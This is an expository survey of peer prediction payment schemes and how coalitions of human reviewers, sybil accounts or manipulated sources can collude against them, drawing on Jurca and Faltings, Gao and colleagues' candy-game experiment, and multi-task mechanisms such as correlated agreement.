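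The most fragile assumption is that members can't talk after seeing their signals. The paper suggests that a website could enforce this by giving workers 30 seconds to answer. If members can talk, even two of them may profit. Suppose Alice and Carol are two of Bob the plumber's 100 clients, and Alice got good work but Carol got bad work. After telling each other this, they both estimate a 70% chance that another client was satisfied. The site's expected payments for "good" and "bad" are equal when that chance is 63%, so both women should now say "good". Against an honest client, Carol expects about 1.09 from saying "good" and 0.78 from saying "bad". Alice's and Carol's reports now also match each other, so both women gain, and the site gets no report of Carol's bad job.

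The paper proves more generally that, under mild conditions on the payments, a group of any fixed size whose members saw different signals can gain by pooling them if the crowd is large enough. One person with several accounts that receive separate signals can do this without talking to anyone, so the threshold of 28 does not protect against this kind of sybil attack.

Coalitions can fare differently when reports are numerical. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) considers a coalition that wants to inflate a combined estimate, and whose members all add the same amount to their honest figures. This brings their reports no closer to each other but moves them away from the honest reports, so the members lose money at every size short of a full coalition, although the loss shrinks as the coalition grows. If they all named the same figure instead, they would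 agree with each other more closely than honest reporters do, and could probably profit.

### Drifting into agreement

If reporters copy whatever has paid well, a crowd can drift into the same behaviour. In *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes simulated this by letting strategies that pay more than average spread through a large population. They used models estimated from students' grading of each other's work in online courses, and some simple invented cases.

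When payments were based on one task at a time, the simulated populations tended to drift towards everyone giving the same report. In one invented example, each rater saw a 0 or a 1 and earned a flat reward for matching another rater. At least half the population started out honest, but it could still end up with everyone saying 0 or everyone saying 1. The reason is similar to the one behind the threshold of 34. If everyone else is honest, an honest rater matches 75% of the time, while a rater who always says 1 matches only 55% of the time. But if more than about 31% of the population always says 1, that strategy earns more than honesty and keeps spreading.

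Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, ran simulations on three million assessments from the online course platform edX, including some in which participants coordinated on signals that carried little information. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* reports that they found collusion to be profitable only with a minimum number of participants. They also found that students gained relatively little from effort under any of the payment rules, because peers often disagreed. By the formula above, such disagreement should also make it easier for a small group to profit.

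### What players did in "Trick or Treat"

Simulated raters follow whatever rule the researcher gives them. Gao and colleagues tested the candy game described earlier on almost 2,000 real workers. Each worker received a dollar plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round. Workers had to pass a quiz on the rules before playing, and the instructions made clear that they could claim either candy and that the clown couldn't check.

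The players knew that the house was equally likely to be one of two types. One type gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both gave out gummy bears the rest of the time. The same players stayed together for the whole game. Gao and colleagues ran four versions with peer payments, as well as the version with a flat fee.

| Version | Players | Pay if all are honest | Pay if all claim the same candy | Average pay earned | Games that reached an uninformative agreement | Games that reached honesty |
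|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.91 | 1.50 or 1.20 | 1.13 | About 46% on M&M's | About 5% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.98 | 1.50 | 1.05 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | Under 5% on a three-to-one split | None |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.57 | Under 2% on M&M's | None |

The threshold formula helps explain why players came to agree so easily in the first version. With three players, two are enough to profit by always claiming M&M's. Once one player does this, another who believes the third is honest can expect about 1.12 from joining in and 0.87 from staying honest. Since players saw a summary of earlier claims, one player who kept claiming M&M's could lead others to join in. About a third of the players claimed M&M's throughout the game, and another third switched to doing so partway through.

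In the second version, agreeing on either candy paid the same, which Gao and colleagues hoped would make coordination harder. About 32% of players started out honest, twice the share in the first version. But gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55% of all candies, and that was enough for many groups to converge on the same answer. Some players wrote afterwards that they chose to report gummy bears once they realised others were more likely to receive them.

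The last two versions compared each player with all three others and removed the reward for unanimity. This largely prevented uninformative agreements but didn't make the groups honest. In the third version, more than half of the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin, perhaps because they couldn't work out the more complicated payments. In the fourth, 26% were always claiming M&M's by the end, even though players would have earned much more if everyone had been honest than if everyone had given the same answer. A requester who removes the profit from collusion may therefore still get poor reports if the reporters don't understand that honesty pays.

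### How far the experiment generalises

The experiment made collusion easier than it would be in many real jobs. Gao and colleagues point out that their players met the same partners in every round, and suggest testing the payments with many players and new random groups each round. Someone who always claimed M&M's couldn't count on influencing their next partners, and the strategy would become profitable only if a large share of the pool also used it.

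Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) raise another objection in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*. The players saw the payments, but nobody told them that honesty was an equilibrium. A real requester would have every reason to explain this and encourage honesty. That might have helped in the fourth version, where honesty paid much more than unanimity. In the first version, though, the players could see that claiming M&M's paid more, and an explanation wouldn't have changed that.

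Other experiments were more encouraging. Shnayder and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Boi Faltings and colleagues in which simple peer payments encouraged effort and workers didn't seem to coordinate on uninformative answers. They suggest this may be because the workers had many possible answers, which makes it harder for strangers to settle on the same one. Gao and colleagues mention an anonymous 2012 survey in which psychologists who were offered a payment designed to reward truth-telling admitted to more questionable research practices than those who weren't. That survey used a different payment rule from the candy game, the Bayesian truth serum, so it doesn't show that the candy game's payments would have worked better in a survey like this.

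## Payments designed to resist coalitions: possibility, impossibility and cost

With a single reference report, no choice of payments makes honesty the best-paid equilibrium. Comparing each report with several others at once gives the requester more payments to set. If four people hire Bob the plumber, the review site can base each client's payment on whether they say "good" or "bad" and on how many of the other three say "good", which makes eight payments to set instead of four. Jurca and Faltings worked out which coalitions the site can resist by setting them well.

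A review site can write its requirements for payments as inequalities. For instance, a client who received bad work must expect to earn at least 1 unit more by reporting "bad" than by reporting "good". An optimisation program then finds the payments that meet every requirement at the lowest expected cost per honest report. Each kind of collusion the site wants to prevent adds more inequalities. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm introduced this approach, which they call automated mechanism design, in 2002.

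The results depend on who colludes, whether colluders can take different roles, and whether they can make side payments. All the results assume two possible signals and non-negative payments, since a website usually can't fine its reviewers.

| Who colludes | Roles | Side payments | What the best payments achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before seeing signals | Same for all | No | Honesty is the only equilibrium in which all follow the same fixed rule |
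| Everyone, before seeing signals | Different | No | Lying equilibria always exist, but none has to be better for every member than honesty |
| Everyone, after seeing signals | Different | No | No strict incentive to be honest |
| Everyone | Different | Yes | Nothing |
| Some, before seeing signals | Same for all | No | Honesty is the only such equilibrium in every simulated case, though nobody has proved it in general |
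| Up to half, before seeing signals | Different | No | Honesty is usually each colluder's best reply to anything the other colluders do |
| One person with all accounts but one | Different | Yes | The person does best by reporting the true number of good and bad experiences |

### What no payment rule can do

A full coalition with side payments is the simplest case. The site sees only reports, so its payments depend only on reports. The combination of reports that earns the group the most in total is therefore the same whether Bob's work was good or bad. The group submits that combination and shares the money.

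If all the clients can talk after seeing their signals, they can remove the strict incentive to be honest without side payments. Suppose Alice learns that exactly two of the other three clients will say "good". She then knows what the site will pay her for saying "good" and for saying "bad". A strict incentive to be honest would require "good" to pay more if she had good work done and "bad" to pay more if she had bad work done, but the amounts are the same in both cases. This argument holds only if Alice knows every report that the site will compare with hers.

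If the clients can talk only beforehand, honesty can be an equilibrium, but it can't be the only one if they can take different roles. The proof constructs a lying equilibrium. Under any incentive-compatible rule, there is some number $m$ such that a client is paid more for saying "good" than "bad" when $m$ others say "good". Let $m+1$ clients always say "good" and the rest always say "bad". Each client who says "good" then has no reason to switch, because $m$ others also say it. If those who say "bad" don't want to switch either, this is an equilibrium. If they do, we move one of them to "good" and check again. The process ends either at a stable split or with everyone saying "good", and in both cases the reports carry no information about Bob.

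The last impossibility result concerns coalitions that leave some honest outsiders. Jurca and Faltings prove that once more than half of the clients collude, a site can't design payments that make honesty each colluder's best reply to anything the other colluders do. Such payments would make any agreement among the colluders irrelevant.

Suppose Alice colludes with two of the other four clients. Her two partners can submit zero, one or two "good" reports, just as the two honest clients can. In one situation, Alice received bad work, and her partners choose their number of "good" reports at random, using the probabilities she would assign to the honest clients' number if she had received good work. In the other, she received good work, and her partners use the probabilities that go with bad work. The total number of "good" reports from the other four clients has the same distribution in both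 situations, so Alice's expected payment for each possible report is also the same. She therefore can't strictly prefer the truthful report in both. The same argument applies whenever Alice has at least as many partners as there are honest clients.

### Paying for agreement with one dissenter

The site can do much better when all clients follow the same instruction, such as one posted on a blog. Its main problem is rewarding unanimity, so Jurca and Faltings instead pay for a report when all but one of the other reports agree with it.

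This takes at least four clients. The site needs one number of other "good" reports at which "bad" pays more, and a higher number at which "good" pays more. The lower number can't be zero, or everyone always saying "bad" would be stable, and the higher number can't be the total number of other clients, or everyone always saying "good" would be stable. With three other clients, the numbers can be one and two. With fewer, there aren't two different numbers between zero and the total.

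Here are the resulting payments for Bob's four clients, along with a cheaper set discussed below. "Tiny" stands for any small positive amount.

| Payments | Report | No others say "good" | One does | Two do | All three do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty is the only equilibrium | "Bad" | 0 | 12.37 | 0 | tiny |
| | "Good" | tiny | 0 | 6.29 | 0 |
| Honesty is the best-paid equilibrium | "Bad" | 1.30 | 4.52 | 0 | 0 |
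| | "Good" | 0 | 0 | 1.26 | 1.30 |

A client who received bad work puts the chance that exactly one of the other three was satisfied at 23%, and that exactly two were at 12%. If the others report honestly, then under the first set of payments she expects to earn 2.84 by reporting "bad" and 0.73 by reporting "good", while a satisfied client expects 1.48 from "good" and 0.48 from "bad". If the others all agree to report "bad" regardless of the work, a client who joins them earns nothing and one who reports "good" earns the tiny amount, so each client has a reason to break the agreement.

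An honest client earns 1.82 on average. Without protection against collusion, the cheapest payments for four clients cost only 1.15 per honest report. Clients then earn money only when all four agree, with 3.27 for four "bad" reports and 1.55 for four "good" ones.

Protection against collusion costs more partly because unanimous reports are stronger evidence than split ones. A client who received bad work thinks three "bad" reports are 16 times as likely as a satisfied client does, but thinks two "bad" reports and one "good" are only 6 times as likely. The site has to offer larger prizes to make a client bet on the weaker evidence.

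The other reason is that clients might all reverse the truth. Prizes of 7.11 and 5.42 would be enough to make honesty an equilibrium, at a cost of 1.37, but reversing the truth would be an equilibrium too. To prevent this, the site has to raise the prize for "bad" until an unhappy client would rather be honest even when everyone else is reversing. With prizes of 12.37 and 6.29, her two possible reports are worth about 1.44 each in that situation, and the tiny payments make the honest one slightly more profitable. The clients would still earn 2.55 on average by all reversing if something bound them to do so.

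### Letting bad equilibria exist but pay less

The site can save money by allowing lying equilibria that nobody would want, as the second set of payments does. Under these payments, clients can all say "bad" or all say "good", and no client gains by deviating alone. But each plan pays slightly less than the 1.30 that honest clients earn on average. This kind of protection requires that no lying equilibrium make every coalition member better off than honesty does.

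This costs 1.30 per honest report, about 29% less than making honesty the only equilibrium. The original two-client rule costs more, at 1.41, and offers no protection. In every scenario Jurca and Faltings study, the weaker guarantee costs less than the stronger one, and comparing more reports reduces the cost of both.

The saving relies on clients being unable to enforce a deal. If all four reversed their reports, they would earn about 1.69 each. The only thing stopping them is that a client who had bad work done would earn very slightly more by telling the truth, and the payments keep that margin as small as possible. In 40–50% of the random problems that Jurca and Faltings solved, making reversal unstable in this way was cheaper than making it pay less than honesty.

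Collusion is harder to prevent when clients can take different roles. With prizes of 12.37 and 6.29, three clients can always say "bad" while the fourth always says "good". The three earn 12.37 each, the fourth gets the tiny payment, and no client gains by switching alone. The fourth would have been better off if everyone were honest, so she should refuse the deal, and without side payments the others can't compensate her. But the clients could draw lots for her role. Each would then expect to earn 9.28, five times the average under honest reporting, and nobody would want to switch after the draw.

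Jurca and Faltings close this gap by moving the tiny payments so that they reward unanimity. The odd one out then gains slightly by joining the others, and the only equilibria left in fixed strategies are honesty and the two unanimous ones, which pay almost nothing. The larger prize must be slightly above 12.37, because the tiny payments no longer help against reversal. Clients who review many tradesmen together could still take turns being the odd one out. Each would give up only a tiny amount on her turn and collect 12.37 on the other three, so the arrangement would need very little trust.

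Strangers who can't talk to each other rarely seem to find such splits. In the third version of Gao and colleagues' candy game, few groups settled on one, even though it paid three players 1.50 each and the fourth 0.90, which matched what a player could expect from honest play. Friends or organised groups might find them more often.

### Clients who toss coins

These guarantees cover only fixed strategies, in which a given signal always leads to the same report. Jurca and Faltings left out random strategies because they thought reporters were unlikely to use strategies that are harder to understand. Designing payments to resist random strategies as well would also make the problem much harder to compute.

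The omission matters in the plumber example. Suppose every client ignores Bob's work and flips a weighted coin, saying "good" with probability 66%. With prizes of 12.37 and 6.29, either report is then worth 2.80, so nobody gains by switching. This equilibrium reveals nothing about Bob and pays more than honesty, which is worth 1.82. Under the cheaper payments, a similar equilibrium is worth only 0.97, while honesty is worth 1.30.

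The third version of the candy game, in which many players came close to tossing a coin, had an equilibrium of this kind. Tossing a fair coin was worth 0.81 a round, compared with 0.90 for honesty, so players lost little by guessing as long as the others were guessing too.

The rule that rewards agreement with one dissenter does worse when reporters learn. In simulations by Shnayder and colleagues, it still let populations drift very close to everyone giving the same report. Near-unanimity can be stable under this rule even though exact unanimity isn't. If 95% of reports are "good" whatever the clients saw, the chance that exactly two of three others say "good" is 13.5%, and the chance that exactly one does is 0.7%. Saying "good" is then worth 0.85 and saying "bad" about 0.09, so the few remaining dissenters have a reason to conform. Shnayder and colleagues conclude that the guarantee for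 fixed strategies is "not robust".

Kong and colleagues worked out all the equilibria of the original peer prediction rule for two signals, including those with random strategies or different roles. By choosing the scoring rule and slightly modifying the payments, they can generally make the honest equilibrium pay strictly more than every other. Their method compares each report with all the others and requires the requester to know the prior. The two signals also can't be equally common, because then a group that reversed the truth would look just like an honest one. This result is stronger than a guarantee about fixed strategies, but it only ranks equilibria, so it doesn't stop a group that can enforce a deal or share its pay.

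### When some clients stay honest

A few honest clients should make collusion harder, and the site can use their reports without knowing who they are. But it has to choose payments to suit the coalition it faces.

A direct calculation shows that when payments reward agreement with one dissenter, three of the four clients can sustain a lying equilibrium even if the fourth is honest. Jurca and Faltings write that honesty is the only equilibrium in this case. If the three always say "bad", the honest client dissents whenever Bob does her a good job, which happens 75% of the time. Each colluder then collects 12.37, for an average of 9.28 overall. A colluder who switched to "good" would get almost nothing, so the collusion is stable without side payments or separate roles.

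Two colluders are easier to resist. Jurca and Faltings calculate payments for a coalition of two of four reporters. A report of "bad" earns 1.575 if none of the other three reports "good" and 3.575 if one does. A report of "good" earns 2.203 if two of the others also report "good" and 0.943 if all three do. Any other combination of reports earns nothing.

These payments make each colluder's report a bet on whether Bob is a good plumber. Averaged over what the two honest clients might say, reporting "good" instead of "bad" gains a colluder about 1.125 if Bob is good and loses 2 if he is bad, whatever the other colluder reports. After good work, Alice thinks Bob is 96% likely to be good, so reporting "good" earns her about 1 more on average than reporting "bad". After bad work, she thinks he is only 32% likely to be good, and reporting "bad" earns her about 1 more. Alice therefore does best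 by reporting truthfully, whatever she has agreed with Carol.

This protection lasts only while they keep their experiences to themselves. If Alice had bad work done and learns that Carol had good work done, she thinks Bob is 74% likely to be good, and she expects about 0.31 more from saying "good" than from saying "bad".

The next table compares four sets of payments for four clients. It gives each client's average pay when everyone is honest, and each colluder's average pay when two, three or four clients always say "bad" and any others are honest.

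| What the payments are designed for | All honest | Two say "bad" | Three say "bad" | Four say "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection against collusion | 1.15 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 3.27 |
| Two colluders | 1.25 | 0.94 | 3.08 | 1.58 |
| Full coalition, honesty best-paid | 1.30 | 1.08 | 3.72 | just under 1.30 |
| Full coalition, honesty the only equilibrium | 1.82 | 2.41 | 9.28 | 0 |

Payments that stop four colluders can be the worst choice against three. Even two colluders would profit on average under the most expensive payments, but their agreement would be unstable because a colluder who had good work done would earn more by breaking it.

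### How the cost grows with the coalition

To test whether the plumber example is typical, Jurca and Faltings generated 5,000 random problems with 2 to 20 possible product types and 5 to 25 reporters. For each problem, they calculated the cheapest payments that make honest reporting every colluder's best response, whatever the other colluders do.

Resisting collusion cost almost nothing extra while less than a third of the reporters colluded. Above that, the cost rose steeply, and Jurca and Faltings describe the rise as exponential, up to the theoretical limit of one half. *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, the first version of their work from 2007, also puts the practical limit at about a third.

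The limit of one half could nearly always be reached if the budget was large enough. Payments that resisted the largest coalition within this limit existed for 99.98% of the problems with 5 reporters and 96.3% of those with 25. In the remaining problems, the largest coalition that any payments could resist was sometimes much smaller.

In a separate comparison of 100 random problems, requiring only that honesty be the sole equilibrium, or the best-paid one, was cheaper and covered larger coalitions, but the payments were much harder to compute. With four possible strategies per person, 25 colluders can divide among them in 3,276 ways, and the program must rule out each division by one of several possible inequalities. The solver could not handle more than 15 reporters. This difficulty is a practical obstacle for large groups, because a site would have to recalculate the payments whenever the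 public estimate of a product changed.

Randomly generated problems may also be a poor guide to real ones. The simulations draw each type's chance of satisfying a buyer uniformly between 0 and 1, so the types often differ a great deal. Payments that resist coalitions would probably cost more in real settings where one reporter's signal gives little information about another's.

### One person with several accounts

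Jurca and Faltings show that payments can in principle resist one person who uses several accounts to control all but one of the reports, as long as the remaining report is honest.

The reason is that the site no longer requires each account to report honestly, only that each person submit the right number of "good" reports. If Alice's five accounts had three good experiences between them, she can attach the three "good" reports to any of the accounts, and the site still gets the correct total.

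The construction treats that number as a forecast. Suppose Alice has $k$ accounts and submits $r$ "good" reports. Let $h$ be 1 if the honest outsider says "good" and 0 otherwise. Write $\tau_G(m)$ and $\tau_B(m)$ for the payments to a "good" and a "bad" report when $m$ of the other reports are "good". The site chooses them so that

$$r\,\tau_G(r-1+h) + (k-r)\,\tau_B(r+h) = S(r,h).$$

The left side is Alice's total pay. The right side is a strictly proper score for the forecast of the outsider's report implied by $r$ good experiences out of $k$, so Alice does best by submitting the true number. Suitable payments always exist, because there are as many payments as equations, $2(k+1)$ of each, and the equations split into small groups that the site can solve separately.

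This is consistent with the rule that strict incentives vanish when everyone shares their signals, because Alice still doesn't know what the outsider will say. It is also consistent with the limit of one half, which applies when every colluder must prefer honesty whatever the others do. Here, Alice chooses all the colluders' reports together.

The price is another matter. For six clients, of whom Alice controls three, the individual payments run up to 45.54 and average 4.95 per honest report. If she controls five, they run up to 1,530 and average about 245 per honest report. (Seven of the figures that Jurca and Faltings print for this case seem to be missing a decimal point. The payments meet the paper's own conditions only if those seven are divided by ten.)

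The cost rises so sharply because Alice already knows nearly everything about Bob. If four of her five accounts received good work, she puts the chance that the outsider was satisfied at 89.88%. If all five did, she puts it at 90.00%. The site must make her prefer one bet by at least 1 at the lower figure and a second bet by at least 1 at the higher figure. The amount by which her total pay rises when the outsider reports being satisfied must therefore be at least 2/0.0012, or about 1,660, greater under the second bet than under the first.

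In the random problems, the cost rose roughly linearly with the share of accounts one person controlled until that share reached one half, and exponentially after that. At any given share, the cost was higher than for separate colluders without side payments.

Payments designed to deter a coalition can give an ordinary client with one account a reason to lie. This happens in Jurca and Faltings's own example for three accounts out of six. After bad work, such a client expects 8.65 from saying "bad" and 22.22 from saying "good". After good work, she expects 3.72 from saying "good" and 7.41 from saying "bad". She should lie in both cases. Jurca and Faltings accept that payments designed for one number of accounts might fail for a smaller number, but the example contradicts their belief that in practice such payments will deter smaller coalitions too. Alice would still report truthfully from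 her three accounts, but only as long as the outsiders are honest against their own interest. A site would have to add the ordinary incentive conditions for single clients to the calculation, which would raise the cost further if the conditions can be met at all.

### What the requester must know

To set these payments, the site must know precisely how common good plumbers are and how often good and bad ones satisfy a client, and the clients must share those beliefs. Suppose a friend has praised Bob so highly that a new client thinks he is 97% likely to be good. With prizes of 12.37 and 6.29, she would say "good" even after bad work, because she would expect 1.29 for saying "good" and 1.10 for telling the truth. Jurca and Faltings note that ordinary incentive-compatible payments can allow for small differences in private information, but that the method for doing this doesn't easily extend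 to payments that resist collusion.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove for a large class of rules that if the requester doesn't know the prior, honesty can't pay strictly more than every equilibrium in which people agree to swap the labels. If Bob's clients all say "bad" for good work and "good" for bad work, their reports look exactly like honest reports about a worse plumber. A site that knows to expect 75% satisfied clients can penalise the swap, but a site without a prior can't tell the two cases apart. Kong and Schoenebeck also construct a rule that needs no prior, under which honesty pays as much as any swap and strictly more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. Swapping does less damage than constant reports if the requester can work out which label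 means what, because the swapped reports still contain the information.

Having more than two possible answers also complicates the design. With two answers, the site has to prevent two misreports, "good" for bad work and "bad" for good. With a five-star scale, it has to prevent twenty, and the other reports can combine in more ways. Jurca and Faltings expect the computation to become exponentially harder and leave efficient methods for future work. They also leave open what happens when several people each control several accounts, which they describe in their 2007 paper as the most realistic case.

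They suggest using the payments for simple yes-or-no jobs, such as checking whether a web service met its contract or labelling images to train a classifier. The assumption of a shared prior is most believable for such jobs. For instance, most people might agree that 98% of raters would correctly spot a face in a decent photograph.

### When the person being judged joins the coalition

So far Bob has had no part in the scheme, but in practice he has more at stake in the reviews than any of his clients, and he can influence what they see. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation. A party called the source knows something the requester wants to know, and can manipulate the signals observers receive about it. One example is a job applicant who misleads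 the people writing references. The main application is networks that pay strangers to provide services such as internet bandwidth, where the operator needs to check what each provider actually supplies.

Whether honest reporting is possible depends on a condition called source identifiability. The source is identifiable if it can never cause the observers to receive the same pattern of signals under two different truths. Someone who saw unlimited signals from the observers could then always work out the truth despite the source's manipulation.

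If the condition fails, no payment rule gives the source a strict incentive to be truthful. The proof resembles the one for clients who share everything they know. Suppose the source can produce the same pattern of signals under two different truths. Its expected pay for each claim is then the same under both, so it can't strictly prefer one claim under the first truth and a different claim under the second. Milionis and colleagues construct a payment rule that makes truthful reporting a strict equilibrium when the condition holds and each observer's signal is informative about the others'.

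Their clearest example is checking a computer's location. Observers at known places estimate its distance from how long it takes to reply. The computer can delay its replies to seem farther away but can't speed them up to seem closer. Suppose a straight road has observers at kilometres 0 and 10. A computer at kilometre 4 can't appear to be at kilometre 7, because it would have to seem closer to the second observer than it is. A computer at kilometre 12 can appear to be at kilometre 15 by delaying both replies. In general, the requester can verify the location only if the observers surround every place where the computer might be.

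When some observers collude with the source, they report whatever it wants. Milionis and colleagues prove that unless the remaining observers can identify the truth by themselves, no payment rule resists the coalition, even if the requester knows exactly who belongs to it. On the road, no payment rule works if the observer at kilometre 10 colludes, because a computer at kilometre 4 can then claim to be anywhere farther from kilometre 0. If one of four observers at the corners of a square colludes, the other three form a triangle that covers only half of the area.

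Collusion-resistant rules exist when the honest observers are numerous and well placed, but Milionis and colleagues conclude that such rules generally don't exist in the settings they consider. The worst case is an open network in which the source can register as many observers as it likes, which is called self-dealing. Every observer might then be the source under another name, and payments can't help. Milionis and colleagues say the operator has to restrict who may join, rely on observers it has other reasons to trust, or do both.

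## Scoring raters across many tasks

When a site asks two clients about one plumber, it can't tell whether both say "good" because he did good work or because they always say "good". It can tell if they report on several plumbers, because clients who report what they saw agree more often about the same plumber than about two different plumbers, while clients who always say "good" agree equally often in both cases. Multi-task peer prediction pays raters based on the difference between these two rates of agreement. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, developed it for questions with two possible answers.

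### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose every plumber in town, including Bob, has an 80% chance of being good, and that Alice and Carol are landlords who hire several of them. Both hire Bob, Alice also hires Frank, and Carol also hires Greg. Alice gets 1 if she and Carol give the same report on Bob, and loses 1 if her report on Frank matches Carol's report on Greg. The site keeps secret which reports it will use for the bonus and which for the penalty, so Alice has no reason to treat Bob differently from Frank.

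If both are honest, they are both satisfied with Bob with probability 0.6525 and both dissatisfied with probability 0.1525, so they agree about him with probability 0.805. Their reports on Frank and Greg match by chance, with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Alice's expected score is therefore 0.805 − 0.625 = 0.18. If both always say "good", she gains 1 for the match on Bob and loses 1 for the match on Frank and Greg, so she scores 0. Reporting by coin toss also scores 0 on average, even if the coin is weighted to give "good" exactly 75% of the time.

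A short formula covers every other strategy. Let $a$ be the chance that a client says "good" after good work, and $b$ the chance that she says it after bad work. The expected score is

$$0.18\,(a_{\text{Alice}}-b_{\text{Alice}})(a_{\text{Carol}}-b_{\text{Carol}}).$$

The difference $a-b$ is 1 for an honest client, 0 for one who ignores the work and −1 for one who reverses the truth. Its absolute value never exceeds 1, so no pair of strategies earns more than 0.18. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest reporting with full effort is the equilibrium that pays raters the most, even when they differ in ability, provided they treat all their tasks alike.

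With ordinary peer prediction payments, 28 raters out of 100 could profit by always saying "high". Here a client who always says "good" earns 0 against every peer, honest or not, so a coalition of any size that does this earns less than honest clients. A coalition that reverses the truth loses whenever the site compares a member with an honest client, and it breaks even only if it includes everybody. Side payments don't help, because no pair can earn more in total than by being honest. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) also cites simulations of raters who learn, in which honesty was much more stable under rules that pay it best.

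The site doesn't need to know any of the plumber probabilities. Each of Alice's reports counts once towards agreement and once towards a deduction. If Bob did bad work for her, she thinks Carol has a 61% chance of saying "bad" about him, compared with 25% about plumbers in general. Saying "bad" therefore adds 0.36 to Alice's expected total, and saying "good" subtracts 0.36. After good work, saying "good" adds 0.12 and saying "bad" subtracts 0.12. Honesty gives her the higher expected total as long as one client's experience makes the same experience more likely for another.

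The incentive weakens when nearly all the items are alike. The honest score of 0.18 equals 2 × (0.9 − 0.15)² × 0.8 × 0.2. (Dasgupta and Ghosh's printed formula omits the first 2.) If 98% of plumbers were good, the score would fall to 0.022, and the site would have to pay eight times as much to give clients the same reason to look. This matters for tasks such as searching thousands of harmless images for a few offensive ones.

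It is also still an equilibrium for everyone to guess, because a client who looks carefully while everyone else guesses earns 0. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a few trusted raters who always report honestly can break this equilibrium, even if the site doesn't know who they are. But if only one peer in ten is trustworthy and the rest guess, looking carefully is worth just 0.018 per task. If clients need at least 0.25 per task to do the work, the site would have to multiply payments by about 14, compared with 1.4 when everyone else is honest.

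### Swapped labels

If Alice and Carol both reverse the truth, both differences in the formula are −1 and their score is again 0.18. Dasgupta and Ghosh think this is unlikely in practice, partly because it is risky. A client who reverses the truth while the other is honest expects a score of −0.18.

If a site doesn't know how common good work is, it can't pay raters more for honest reports than for reports in which they all swap "good" and "bad", because the swapped reports look like honest ones from a town with worse plumbers. At best, it can pay the same for honesty and a consistent swap, and less for everything else.

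### When there are more than two answers

Rewarding exact agreement can go wrong when some answers are similar. Suppose two students grade essays as weak, fair or strong. The table uses invented numbers to show how much more often each pair of grades occurs on the same essay than on two different essays.

| | Weak | Fair | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | +0.06 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Fair | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
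| Strong | −0.08 | −0.05 | +0.13 |

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, honest graders earn the sum of the diagonal entries, 0.22. If they agree to write "weak" whenever they think an essay is weak or fair, they also collect the two entries of 0.02 and earn 0.26. The requester can no longer tell weak essays from fair ones.

Shnayder and colleagues fix this with the correlated agreement mechanism, which treats two grades as matching whenever their entry in the table is positive. A "weak" and a "fair" on the same essay now count as agreement, and the same pair on two different essays counts towards the deduction. Honest graders earn 0.26, the sum of all the positive entries. Any other pair of strategies only changes which entries are counted, and no selection can sum to more than that. A grader who always gives the same grade earns zero, because the entries counted are then whole rows or columns,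 each of which sums to zero.

Under this guarantee, called informed truthfulness, no strategies pay more than honesty, and strategies that ignore the essays pay strictly less. But in this example merging "weak" and "fair" still pays 0.26, the same as honesty, because those two grades have positive entries in the same places. A longer scale can avoid this. If each of five grades has positive entries only for itself and its neighbours, no two grades have the same pattern, so merging any two pays less than honesty.

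Shnayder and colleagues checked how common these patterns are in 325,523 assessments of students' work on 104 questions from 17 online courses. Exact agreement was a safe basis for payment in only about a third of the questions with three grades, and in none of those with four or five. In roughly half of all questions, no two grades shared a pattern.

Shnayder and colleagues prove that for some sets of three answers, two of which mirror each other, no scoring table makes honesty strictly best in a multi-task rule of this type. Under any table, raters can do at least as well as they would by being honest, either by reporting one of the two mirrored answers for both or by having one rater swap them.

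The requester needs to know only which entries are positive, not their sizes. It can estimate the signs from the reports by splitting the tasks into two halves and using each half to decide which answers match in the other. Raters can gain little by trying to influence these estimates, because even if they could choose the scoring table themselves, they would earn the most by choosing the true one and reporting honestly. The method needs a large number of tasks, which grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, and its guarantee has a small margin of error.

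### The score as a measure of information

These payments reward raters for the mutual information between their reports, which measures how much the reports reveal about each other. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) uses this idea to explain why honest reporting earns high payments.

One way to measure mutual information is to add up the absolute values of the entries in a table like the one above. For the plumbers, each of the four entries has an absolute value of 0.09, so the total is 0.36. For the essays, the total is 0.52. Both totals are twice the honest score under correlated agreement, because the entries sum to zero and so the positive ones make up half the total.

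Suppose Alice turns what she saw into a report by any rule, including a random one. Her report is connected to Carol's only through what she saw, so the rule can lose information about Carol's report but can't create any. If Alice gives the wrong report a fifth of the time at random, for example, $a-b$ falls to 0.6 and her score against an honest Carol drops from 0.18 to 0.108. Garbling her report therefore can't raise a payment that equals the mutual information between the two reports.

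Honesty is then Alice's best strategy whatever Carol does. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule doesn't guarantee this, because under it Alice should reverse her reports if Carol does. A mutual-information payment doesn't depend on the direction of the relationship between their reports, so Alice loses nothing by staying honest. Her honesty never lowers Carol's pay either, so a group of colluders can't raise anybody's pay by agreeing to garble their reports.

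Whether merging grades lowers the score depends on the measure used. Under Claude Shannon's measure, the usual one, merging "weak" and "fair" in the essay example reduces the mutual information from 0.276 to 0.271 bits. Honesty is then strictly better, but by less than 2%, so even a small saving of effort could outweigh the difference.

Mutual information depends on the true frequency of each pair of reports, which a requester with a limited number of tasks can only estimate. Kong and Schoenebeck's guarantee is therefore exact only when the number of tasks is unlimited.

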